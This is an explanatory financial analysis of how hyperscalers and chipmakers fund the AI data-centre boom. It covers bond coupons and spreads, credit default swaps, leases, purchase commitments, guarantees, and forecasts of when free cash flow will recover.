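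| Borrower | When it set the terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29 October | $25 billion |
| Oracle | Early November | $10 billion |
| Alphabet | 2 November | €6 billion |
| Meta | 3 November | $15 billion |
| Meta | 4 November | €9 billion |

Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. They have also signed leases on unfinished data centres, ordered chips and electricity years in advance, and promised to cover some losses at other companies. Most of these commitments do not count as debt, and together they are several times larger than the debt.

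### What the borrowing costs

Investors who buy a bond receive fixed interest, called the coupon, until the company repays the principal. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all sold dollar bonds that mature in 2046, so their costs are easy to compare:

| | S&P rating | Coupon | Yearly interest on $1 billion | Interest over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 6.15% | $61.5 million | $1.23 billion |
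| Meta | AA− | 7.35% | $73.5 million | $1.47 billion |
| Oracle | BBB− | 8.65% | $86.5 million | $1.73 billion |

For every $1 billion it borrows, Oracle will pay $500 million more in interest over 20 years than Microsoft would on the same amount. When a company borrows to cover a cash deficit, the interest makes its later deficits slightly larger.

The coupon also determines how much a data centre has to earn to cover its interest. The hypothetical site used to illustrate Jassy's payback argument returned about 17% a year before tax, far more than any of these rates. If cheaper new chips cut that return to 8%, Microsoft and Meta would still earn more than they paid in interest, but Oracle would lose money.

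#### Spreads

Lenders set the interest rate on a company's bond by adding a spread to the yield on a government bond of the same length, mainly to compensate for the risk that the company will not repay them. Atkins reports that Microsoft's new ten-year bonds pay 5.55%, a spread of 65 basis points (0.65 percentage points) over US Treasury bonds, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.90%.

In 2017, Microsoft sold ten-year bonds with a 3.3% coupon and a spread of 85 basis points over Treasuries. Lenders now charge Microsoft less for risk, but it pays much more interest because the Treasury yield has doubled.

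The spread over Treasury yields adds much more to Oracle's borrowing costs than to Microsoft's or Meta's. Microsoft's 30-year bonds pay 6.25%, which is 0.95 percentage points over Treasuries, so long-term Treasury yields were about 5.3%. Measured against that rate, the spreads on the 2046 bonds were roughly 0.85 percentage points for Microsoft, 2 for Meta and 3.35 for Oracle. These are estimates, since the companies sold their bonds on different days.

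The euro sales allow a closer comparison between Meta and Alphabet because both companies sold bonds with similar maturities within two days. Meta's spreads over the standard euro benchmark were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as Alphabet's (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*). The difference in total interest was proportionally smaller because both companies pay the same benchmark rate plus their spread. Meta's 2038 bonds yield 5.426%, compared with 4.894% on Alphabet's 2039 bonds.

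Meta has lower credit ratings than Alphabet, and S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative on 30 October. Meta was also new to the euro market, where Alphabet had borrowed before.

The euro prices show that lenders consider Meta riskier than Alphabet, but not that they are especially worried about Meta's distant future, because Meta's spreads were about the same multiple of Alphabet's at every length. Ehsan suggests that lenders charge Meta the most for the years when the returns on AI are hardest to forecast, and Meta's spread did rise from 103 basis points on the bonds due in 2031 to 333 on those due in 2065. But nearly every company pays more to borrow for longer, and Microsoft's spread doubled between its five-year and 30-year bonds.

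Investors placed €53 billion of orders for Meta's €9 billion of euro bonds, a record for a European corporate sale. Alphabet received just over €17 billion of orders for its €6 billion of bonds. Meta probably attracted more orders partly because it offered more interest. The demand let Meta cut its spreads by about 37 basis points from its first offer, saving about €33 million a year if the cut was the same on every bond.

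Meta can easily afford the interest. Its euro bonds cost about €479 million a year. If it pays an average of 7.35% on the $15 billion it borrowed in dollars, the two bond sales together will cost about $1.6 billion a year. A full year of that interest equals 5% of the cash its operations generated in the third quarter.

#### The extra yield on a new bond

A company selling a lot of bonds at once usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds, a difference traders call a new-issue concession. In the week of Microsoft's sale, its existing bonds due in 2057 were trading at 74 basis points over Treasuries, and its new bonds due in 2056 paid 95. The 21-point difference costs Microsoft $2.1 million a year for each $1 billion it borrowed.

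Some of that difference may come from the old bonds themselves. Their coupon is only 4.5%, so they trade well below face value and may appeal to different buyers. The bonds' spread had also widened by about 15 basis points during October, so Microsoft would have paid less by borrowing a month earlier.

Even Microsoft's top credit rating gave it little advantage at first. It opened by offering up to 1.35 percentage points over Treasuries on its 40-year bonds, about the same as comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Opening spreads often narrow as orders arrive, as Meta's did, and *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reported that investors ordered more than four times the amount Microsoft was selling. The next day, after disappointing news from Amazon and the chipmaker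 Intel, spreads on three of the new bonds widened by two or three basis points, leaving their first buyers with a small loss.

#### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer usually pays a fixed yearly fee, plus a lump sum at the start that reflects the current risk. If the company defaults, the seller covers the loss. Moltzen gives the cost of protecting $10 million of debt for five years. The table adds up the payments, assuming no default and the same yearly fee for Oracle on both dates:

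| Company | Date | Lump sum | Yearly fee | Five-year total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2024 | −$260,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 | 0.5% |
| Oracle | 30 November 2026 | about $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | 3.0% |
| Nvidia | 30 November 2026 | $156,000 | $100,000 | $656,000 | 1.3% |
| CoreWeave | 30 November 2026 | about $2,300,000 | $500,000 | $4,800,000 | 9.6% |

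In 2024, traders considered Oracle so safe that buyers of protection against an Oracle default received the lump sum instead of paying it. That protection now costs about six times as much. Protection against a default by CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, costs three times as much as protection against an Oracle default. The 2026 averages slightly understate the true price, because buyers pay the lump sum years before the last yearly fee.

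These prices give a rough idea of the chance of default. Suppose Oracle's bonds would be worth 40% of their face value after a default, so the seller of protection would lose 60%. If protection costs 3% a year, the seller breaks even when Oracle has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, or about 23% over five years.

Traders probably think Oracle is less likely to default than the price of protection on its debt implies. Sellers of that protection want a profit for taking the risk, and some investors may buy it to guard against a wider fall in AI companies. The price is a better guide to how worries about Oracle have changed than to how likely the company is to default.

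InternetUA reported that in late October, protection against default cost about 1.16% a year for Meta's debt and 2.75% for Oracle's. The cost for Oracle seems to have risen further in November, even though the company had just raised $20 billion.

#### Replacing older, cheaper debt

Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have to repay $9.5 billion of bonds in the first half of 2027, and Moltzen lists another $5.75 billion due from Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet later that year. The companies issued these bonds when interest rates were low, and pay between 0.8% and 4.55% on them.

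Refinancing this debt will not strain them much. Even at 8.65%, the highest rate Oracle agreed to in November, interest on the whole $15.25 billion would be $1.3 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 150 times that on capex in the third quarter. New borrowing for data centres will therefore affect their interest bills far more than the old bonds will.

### How much the market has lent

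Estimates of AI-related borrowing in 2026 range from less than $200 billion to nearly $700 billion, mainly because they cover different borrowers. The broadest estimate, from the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, is more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes several of the other estimates.

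| Billions of dollars in 2026 | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Bonds the five hyperscalers sold in the United States up to 30 October | Atkins |
| 228–296 | All bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | EconoTimes |
| more than 313 | Bonds sold by cloud companies and data centre developers up to late October | InternetUA |
| about 368 | AI-related bonds with investment-grade ratings | EconoTimes |
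| 599 | AI-related debt of all ratings | EconoTimes |
| more than 680 | Debt tied to advanced computing up to October | Lichtenberg |

The range for the five hyperscalers probably reflects when each estimate was made. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists about $229 billion in bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, including about $71 billion in foreign currencies. That total is close to the low end of the range. Adding the $67 billion borrowed from 29 October to 5 November, which the list leaves out, gives $296 billion, the high end.

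The Federal Reserve's total covers many borrowers besides the hyperscalers. It includes public bond sales and bonds sold only to large institutions, but excludes some private placements, in which a borrower deals directly with a few investors. The $599 billion estimate follows different rules, so the difference between the two totals does not measure any particular kind of debt.

All these totals measure new borrowing during the year. The Federal Reserve put the outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing, including debt from earlier years, at more than $1.1 trillion. It warned that private loans make the full amount hard to measure.

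Borrowing has grown by every count. The Federal Reserve's total was about five times the $130 billion it counted for all of 2023. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The hyperscalers' US bond sales rose from less than $17 billion in 2024 to $93.3 billion in 2025 and $182 billion by the end of October 2026. Atkins also found that ten of the 21 largest US bond issues ever were sold in 2026, though not all by hyperscalers.

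#### The case for calm in the bond market

There is little sign yet that so much borrowing has raised interest costs for other companies. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s, measured in basis points. High Treasury yields support demand for these bonds, because many investors care about the total interest they receive rather than the spread. Invesco may own bonds from the companies he writes about.

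Brill also calculated that the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA had grown by $323 billion. The additional EBITDA would cover the new debt in little more than a year. But EBITDA doesn't subtract capital spending, which is the reason they are borrowing. Capex is using up all their operating cash, so they could repay the debt from earnings only if they built less.

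Lenders have already become more careful about data centre projects. Brill says they prefer finished buildings to construction sites, and want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral. These demands mostly affect developers and special-purpose vehicles, which borrow against particular sites. They can also affect hyperscalers, because to get a loan a developer may ask its tenant for a longer lease or a guarantee.

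### Obligations that do not count as debt

The Federal Reserve's November report was the first to include a section on borrowing for data centres. It covered Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and two chip companies, Nvidia and Broadcom. Together, the seven had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, plus more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that it had already done so by the middle of the year. Their other obligations were almost four times as large as this debt. Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) that these obligations had also grown faster.

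The Federal Reserve did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, reconstructed one from the filings closest to the end of June:

| Obligation | Billions of dollars | Largest known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | Alphabet 707, Nvidia 279 |
| Leases that have not begun | 1,140 | Microsoft 329 |
| Guarantees for other companies | 115 | Alphabet 51, Broadcom 29, Meta 28 |
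| Total | about 3,180 | |

The result is close to the Federal Reserve's total, so the breakdown is probably about right. In that breakdown, guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of the obligations, and the rest is what the seven have agreed to buy or rent for themselves.

Each obligation affects cash at a different time:

| Obligation | When the company pays | Effect on free cash flow |
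|---|---|---|
| Bond | Interest every year, principal at the end | Interest reduces it |
| Operating lease | Rent once the site is ready | All the rent reduces it |
| Finance lease | Rent once the site is ready | The interest part reduces it; Meta also subtracts the principal |
| Order for chips or servers | Usually around delivery | Reduces it as capex |
| Contract for electricity or other services | As the supplier delivers | Reduces it through operating cash flow |
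| Guarantee | Only if a specified loss occurs | None unless the company has to pay |

#### Leases

A signed lease appears on the balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the building. Until then, the company discloses it in the notes to its accounts, where the total is the undiscounted sum of all future rent.

A hypothetical 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, on a site that will open in two years, would appear in the notes as $15 billion. But a dollar due in 2040 is worth less than a dollar today, because the company can earn interest on its money in the meantime. At 6% interest, the company would need to set aside about $8.6 billion today to cover all the rent, which is the fairer figure to compare with debt.

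If all the leases had similar terms, the $1.14 trillion would be equivalent to about $660 billion of debt. But the terms vary a lot. Some of Meta's leases run as long as 30 years, which would make the difference between the two figures larger.

#### Purchase contracts

Many purchase contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it does not need it. A company that has agreed to buy $1 billion of electricity a year but uses only $600 million worth still owes the full $1 billion. These contracts do not count as debt because the supplier has not yet delivered anything.

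Alphabet's contracts, which cover computer equipment and other supplies, energy, and content, are by far the largest known. Cape Fear Advisors put the total at $707 billion in mid-2026, and Alphabet's commitments to future purchases have since reached $924 billion. If both figures use the same definition, the company added $217 billion in about three months, more than its operations generated in all of the previous year.

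Much of this spending is already in the companies' capex plans. When Alphabet orders servers in 2026 for 2027, the order is a purchase commitment in 2026 and becomes capex in 2027. Adding the commitments to capex forecasts would therefore count many of the same servers twice. At its third-quarter pace of capex, Alphabet would take about four and a half years to spend $924 billion, though some of that money will go to energy and content instead.

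#### Guarantees

Alphabet has promised $43.8 billion of support to entities that own data centres, which makes up most of its guarantees. Meta has guaranteed the value of buildings it rents in Louisiana, but has recorded no liability because it considers it unlikely that it will have to pay.

The June breakdown predates the largest guarantee. In August, Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of payments at a data centre campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio for OpenAI. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or stopped paying. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, and it shrinks over 20 years. Including it nearly doubles total guarantees to $220 billion, about 7% of all the obligations.

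Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow, because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit rather than OpenAI's. But OpenAI is also one of the biggest customers for Nvidia's chips, so if it failed, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay out on the guarantee at the same time. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, which have large contracts with OpenAI, would lose revenue too.

### Why the totals cannot be added together

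The same money often appears in several companies' obligations. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a data centre, which a cloud company agrees to rent for $15 billion over 15 years. The cloud company also guarantees up to $3 billion of the building's value and orders $20 billion of chips to put in it. The chipmaker then orders $8 billion of memory and other parts. In billions of dollars, the obligations are:

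| Obligation | Amount | Who ultimately pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's debt | 8 | Cloud company, through its rent |
| Lease | 15 | Cloud company |
| Guarantee | 3 | Cloud company, if the building loses value |
| Order for chips | 20 | Cloud company |
| Chipmaker's order for parts | 8 | Cloud company, through the price of the chips |
| Total | 54 | |

The obligations add up to $54 billion, but the cloud company will pay at most $38 billion for the whole project. The other $16 billion is money that the developer and the chipmaker receive from the cloud company and pass on. The Federal Reserve's figures overlap in a similar way. Part of Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments is for chips that Alphabet, Microsoft and others have agreed to buy, and the $680 billion of borrowing includes debt that developers will repay with rent from hyperscalers.

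Adding the published estimates together would double-count even more obligations. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, put hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion, EconoTimes reported. The Federal Reserve's totals, $800 billion of debt and $3 trillion of other obligations, add up to nearly the same amount. The central banks probably counted much the same obligations, though they may have included different companies.

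In July, Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion of spending commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. This total is lower mainly because it leaves out Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom. Alphabet had about $900 billion, roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, and Meta had about $700 billion, half of it in data centre leases.

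Bloomberg's July figure of $900 billion for Alphabet included leases as well as purchases, while the later figure of $924 billion covers only purchases. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show how much Alphabet's commitments have grown.

### Whether the companies could absorb the losses

The Federal Reserve wrote that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn". In context, this is closer to a warning that losses at weaker companies could spread to the largest firms, though Moltzen reads it as reassurance that those firms can afford the losses. The Federal Reserve added that these firms' exposure could be much larger than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

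Most of the hyperscalers could probably still cope. Alphabet's $51.4 billion of guarantees equal about a fifth of the cash and securities it held in June, and Meta's $28 billion equal about a third of its September reserve. Either company could pay its guarantees in full without borrowing, and would have to only if several projects failed badly at once.

The leases also look manageable for the group as a whole. If they last 15 years on average, the rent will be about $76 billion a year, or about a tenth of the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Oracle is the exception, since its rent could take more than half of its recent operating cash flow.

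The purchase contracts are the most worrying of these obligations. Alphabet's total $924 billion, about five years of its current operating cash flow. It will have no trouble paying if cloud customers keep buying capacity, because the equipment will bring in revenue. If demand fell, its income would shrink while it still had to pay for much of what it had ordered. How much it could cancel or delay depends on contract terms that the totals do not show.

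#### Who else could lose money

Investors and banks carry part of the risk. The Federal Reserve found that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, utilities and other borrowers connected with the building boom. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt. The Federal Reserve still described the banking system as sound.

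The links between these companies make losses harder to trace. As with Amazon and Anthropic, some of the money that hyperscalers and chipmakers invest in AI developers may come back to them as sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was more likely to spread to others. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also cautioned that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand is real.

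Barr was concerned that investors who do not know where the risk lies may all sell at once when market sentiment changes. In a small survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in September and October, 20 of 23 market contacts (87%) named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring.

Leases and purchase contracts also make it harder for the companies to stop spending. Amazon ended its last period of negative free cash flow partly by building fewer warehouses. A company that has signed 15-year building leases and ordered chips in advance can still cut its other plans, but it has to pay for those commitments.

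## Will free cash flow recover? Forecasts and arguments

Most forecasters expect the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall further in 2027 and to turn positive again by about 2029. They assume that operating cash flow will keep growing quickly while capex growth slows sharply. Growth in operating cash flow depends on demand for AI, and the slowdown in capex depends partly on whether each company thinks it can safely build less than its rivals.

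### Forecasts for 2027 and later

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it counts as hyperscalers (the usual five plus SpaceX), with no recovery until 2029. The rating agency's models generally assume a turning point in 2028, when revenue accelerates and capex growth slows. The forecast looks too pessimistic for Microsoft, which expects positive free cash flow in fiscal 2027, though S&P may calculate it differently.

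Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and to be positive by 2029. He cites a projection that their EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling. Operating cash flow will grow more slowly than EBITDA if interest and tax bills rise faster than earnings.

*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the research firm Arete expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate. That total is hard to reconcile with the companies' plans. If it covers 2026 to 2028, it averages $600 billion a year, less than the four plan to spend in 2026. If it covers only 2027 and 2028, the businesses would generate an average of $600 billion a year, less than the roughly $700 billion annual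 pace of the third quarter of 2026. The $600 billion gap is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

| Forecast | Companies | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average, July | Five | Just under $1 trillion in 2027 | Slightly negative in 2027 |
| S&P, August | Six | More than $1.3 trillion by 2027 | Negative in 2026 and 2027, recovery in 2029 |
| Arete, September | Four | $1.8 trillion through 2028 | −$600 billion in total |
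| Brill, November | Hyperscalers | Growth slows after 2027 | About −$200 billion in 2027, positive by 2029 |

#### What S&P's forecast implies

S&P also assumes that the six companies will spend more than $7 trillion in the five years through 2030 (Nangle, 2026, *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*). If they spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, that leaves $4.9 trillion for the next three years. Capex would have to grow by about 12% a year after 2027, compared with more than 60% in 2027.

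On that path, capex reaches about $1.63 trillion in 2029. The five companies' operating cash flow is on track to reach about $750 billion in 2026, so it would have to grow by about 30% a year to match capex by 2029. Including SpaceX's cash flow would lower that rate slightly. The five companies' operating cash flow grew by 29% in the first nine months of 2026, so the recovery S&P forecasts would require them to keep up that pace for three more years from a much larger base.

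S&P has little direct evidence that the spending will pay off. Nangle notes that the companies do not quantify their returns on AI, so the agency assumes they know what they are doing and the investment will work out. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's digital infrastructure research, said the biggest risk to the companies' ratings is that the expected profits don't arrive, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). He said S&P might change its view if spending clearly became unsustainable, for instance because competition for revenue was too intense.

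#### How quickly forecasts have gone out of date

In December 2025, Bank of America expected the five companies to have $1.1 trillion of operating cash flow and $632 billion of capex in 2029 (Fortune, 2025). That would have left $468 billion of free cash flow. By autumn 2026, four of the five together planned to spend more than $632 billion on capex that year.

S&P has also changed its forecasts. Earlier in 2026, it had expected the five companies' capex to reach $1 trillion only in 2029 and their free cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. For Oracle, S&P raised its forecast deficit for fiscal 2027 from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, PPC Land reports.

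Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that analysts' average forecast for the five companies' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to around $730 billion in July. If 2027 capex also rose just 10% above the expected $1.15 trillion, the free cash flow deficit would grow by $115 billion, more than half the deficit Brill expects at the low point.

### The $1.57 of capex for each added dollar

In the same Reuters article, Murugaboopathy and Dogra compared how much capex and operating cash flow would grow. Analysts expected the five companies to generate about $340 billion more operating cash in 2027 than in 2025, and to spend roughly $534 billion more on capex:

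534 ÷ 340 = 1.57

The companies spend an additional $1.57 for each additional dollar their operations bring in, so free cash flow falls by 57 cents per dollar, or $194 billion in total.

A ratio above 1 means that free cash flow is shrinking, but whether it turns negative depends on where it started. Bank of America's growth rates imply operating cash flow of about $564 billion and capex of about $400 billion in 2025. Adding the increases gives, in billions of dollars:

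| | 2025 | Increase | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 564 | 340 | 904 |
| Capex | 400 | 534 | 934 |
| Free cash flow | 164 | −194 | −30 |

The article's statement that capex will exceed free cash flow by 2027 should refer to operating cash flow. Capex exceeds free cash flow whenever it takes more than half of operating cash flow, as it already did in 2025. Analysts expected total free cash flow to turn negative by 2027, and it did so in 2026.

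### What a recovery would take

A small model shows how the timing depends on growth. It starts in 2027 with operating cash flow of $950 billion and capex of $1,150 billion for the five companies together. That capex is midway between $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion, and the resulting deficit of $200 billion matches Brill's forecast. If operating cash flow then grows at a rate g each year and capex at a rate k, they are equal after t years when:

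950 × (1 + g)^t = 1,150 × (1 + k)^t

The table gives the first calendar year with positive free cash flow:

| Yearly growth in operating cash flow | Capex rises 20% a year | Capex rises 12% a year | Capex levels off | Capex falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Never | 2035 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 20% | Never | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 25% | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 30% | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |

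Free cash flow recovers within two years at any of these growth rates if capex levels off. If capex keeps rising, the recovery date depends heavily on small differences in growth rates. For example, with capex rising 12% a year, recovery takes five years longer if cash flow grows at 15% rather than 20%.

A later recovery also means a larger total deficit. If operating cash flow grows by 25% and capex by 20%, the free cash flow deficits from 2027 to 2031 add up to about $760 billion, before any dividends or buybacks.

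The model treats the two growth rates as independent, although the companies need new data centres to keep increasing their cloud revenue. Their tax bills would also rise if capital spending levelled off.

#### The cost of replacing servers

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre campus, and property and power infrastructure the other third. If the equipment lasts six years, companies will have to pay to replace today's purchases in the early 2030s.

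The next table applies that two-thirds share to the five companies' capex. They spent $1.1 trillion from 2021 to 2025, according to CFO Dive, including about $400 billion in 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last two rows use estimates of future spending.

| Year of purchase | Capex | Equipment | Replacement due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 (yearly average) | 175 | 120 | 2027–2030 |
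| 2025 | 400 | 270 | 2031 |
| 2026 | 800 | 530 | 2032 |
| 2027 | 1,150 | 770 | 2033 |

If capex stays at $1,150 billion, replacing old servers will take about a tenth of it in 2028 and two-thirds in 2033, by which time it will use the whole equipment budget. After that, operating cash flow could not keep growing by 20% a year unless the companies charged more, got more work out of each dollar of chips or earned more from software.

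If the companies stopped expanding after 2027 and their operating cash flow stayed at $950 billion a year, free cash flow would jump to $830 billion in 2028, because little of the equipment would be old enough to replace. It would fall to $420 billion in 2032 and $180 billion in 2033. The average for 2028 through 2033 would be about $630 billion a year, which is a better guide to what the business earns than the first years after the halt.

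These replacement costs are rough estimates because they include Amazon's warehouses, which do not need new servers, and assume constant prices. Better chips would lower the cost of the same computing power, and higher memory prices would raise it.

### Arguments for recovery

#### Contracts and cloud growth

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle have a combined backlog of about $2.5 trillion. If they turn half of it into operating cash, they will receive $1.25 trillion over the life of the contracts, only slightly more than the capex the model projects for 2027 alone. The backlog makes it more likely that customers will pay for new capacity, but it can't fund several years of building by itself.

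The rest has to come from revenue growth. According to 王, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier.

On S&P's path, annual operating cash flow must rise by about $880 billion by 2029. If companies keep half of each additional dollar of revenue as cash, they need about $1.76 trillion more in annual revenue. Three more years of 56% growth at the three cloud businesses would add about $1.2 trillion of that. Growth of 40% a year, close to what Jassy expects from AWS, would add less than $800 billion. The rest would have to come from advertising, software and Oracle.

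#### Demand that exceeds supply

All the large cloud companies report more demand for computing power than they can meet. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, told the Financial Times that they were "all trying to catch up on demand right now". Jassy's payback argument depends on this shortage, because it means a new data centre starts earning as soon as it opens.

A current shortage is better evidence of demand today than of demand for capacity that will open in 2028. Customers who fear missing out may order early or ask several suppliers for the same capacity, and suppliers may all open new data centers at around the same time. Signed contracts are better evidence than waiting lists, if the customers can pay.

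#### The choice to spend less

The deficit is partly a choice. In the model, the companies would break even in 2027 if they spent $950 billion instead of $1,150 billion, which would still be 19% more than in 2026. Post also noted that they began this cycle with strong balance sheets, so a short period of negative free cash flow is less risky for them than for most companies.

Purchase contracts and leases limit how quickly the largest cloud companies can slow their spending, but competition may be the larger obstacle. A company that stops building while customers are waiting gives its rivals a chance to sign those customers.

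### Arguments against recovery

#### Rivals that have to match each other

Christian Leuz, the Chicago accounting professor, compared the data centre boom to capital cycles in telecoms and chemicals. In these cycles, good returns lead every company to expand at once. The new capacity opens at the same time, prices fall, and owners keep selling as long as the price covers their running costs, because they have already paid for the buildings. Margins stay low until demand catches up or old capacity closes.

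Leuz told the Financial Times that companies "have to invest when their competition invests" and called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. An invented pair of cloud companies shows how it works. The table gives the first company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds back | 50 | 20 |
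| First company builds | 70 | 30 |

In a hypothetical example with two companies, each earns more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 50 each by holding back. The same incentive may keep capex rising, and so reduce free cash flow, even after executives begin to doubt the returns.

The best reply to Leuz's argument is that there is no dilemma if the market grows enough. If both companies would earn 60 by building, expansion benefits them both. Cloud profits fit this case so far, since operating margins at AWS and Google Cloud widened during 2026. But the argument is about what happens when the capacity now under construction opens, which 2026 margins can't show.

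#### Chips that wear out or fall behind

In the model, keeping the capacity built by 2027 costs an average of $320 billion a year if equipment lasts six years. If it lasts only three, the cost rises to about $520 billion a year, and average free cash flow after a halt falls from $630 billion to $430 billion.

Oracle, however, has resold four-year-old GPUs at higher prices. Van Nieuwerburgh also expects cheaper computing to increase total demand, because it makes more uses worthwhile. This effect, known as the Jevons paradox, could support the income from older chips, but only if customers' spending grows fast enough to offset the lower price of each task.

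Servers' short lives also help if companies build too much capacity. Surplus servers wear out in about six years, while surplus chemical plants may stay open for decades. A company can save cash and reduce the surplus by not replacing servers that wear out.

#### Dependence on two AI developers

OpenAI has committed to spend $300 billion at Oracle and more than $100 billion at Amazon, and it accounts for at least $218 billion of Microsoft's backlog. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion with its computing suppliers. These commitments total about $1.0 trillion, or 40% of the four cloud companies' combined backlog if that backlog includes all of them. The true share may differ, because Anthropic's total could include suppliers other than these four and OpenAI's figures are minimums.

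OpenAI's part alone comes to about $103 billion a year when spread over six years. Monitor Daily reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027. Even then, computing from these three suppliers would cost slightly more than OpenAI's total revenue, so the company would still need investors' money.

Raising that money can be difficult. The Decoder reports that the Japanese investment company SoftBank had to cut a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value the shares. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing to 2027.

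S&P thinks Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own services and have large financial reserves, while Oracle is in a tougher position. Using the capacity this way would avoid waste but would replace little of the lost income unless those services brought in new customers. S&P also thinks OpenAI's failure would seriously damage even the stronger companies' balance sheets.

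#### Cloud companies that fund their own customers

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that buys its services, free cash flow can look better than the company's real cash position. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends $8 billion on its cloud. Serving the developer costs $3 billion. In billions of dollars:

| | Effect |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | +5 |
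| Investment in the developer | −10 |
| Change in the company's cash | −5 |
| Free cash flow reported, before capex | +5 |

Free cash flow excludes the purchase of the stake, so it rises by $5 billion while the company's bank balance falls by $5 billion. The company also owns a stake that may prove valuable. But if the company stopped investing and the developer found no other funding, the revenue would disappear.

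The main defence of these investments is that they are small compared with the contracts. Amazon has invested or promised up to about $33 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Most of that money must therefore come from Anthropic's customers, which would make the demand real, or from other investors. If those investors are other cloud companies and chipmakers, the financing would still be circular.

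### How far the telecom boom is a guide

In its November report, the Federal Reserve compared data centre construction with the telecom investment boom that began in the 1990s. According to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecom boom. But the Federal Reserve also found an important difference, which is that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

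Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the size and speed of three booms. The table uses his figures as reported by 鲍, in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最*:

| | Telecom | Housing | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of US GDP | 1.2% (2000) | 6.6% (2005) | 3.1% (2027, forecast) |
| Rise during the boom, percentage points | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Fastest yearly rise, percentage points | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

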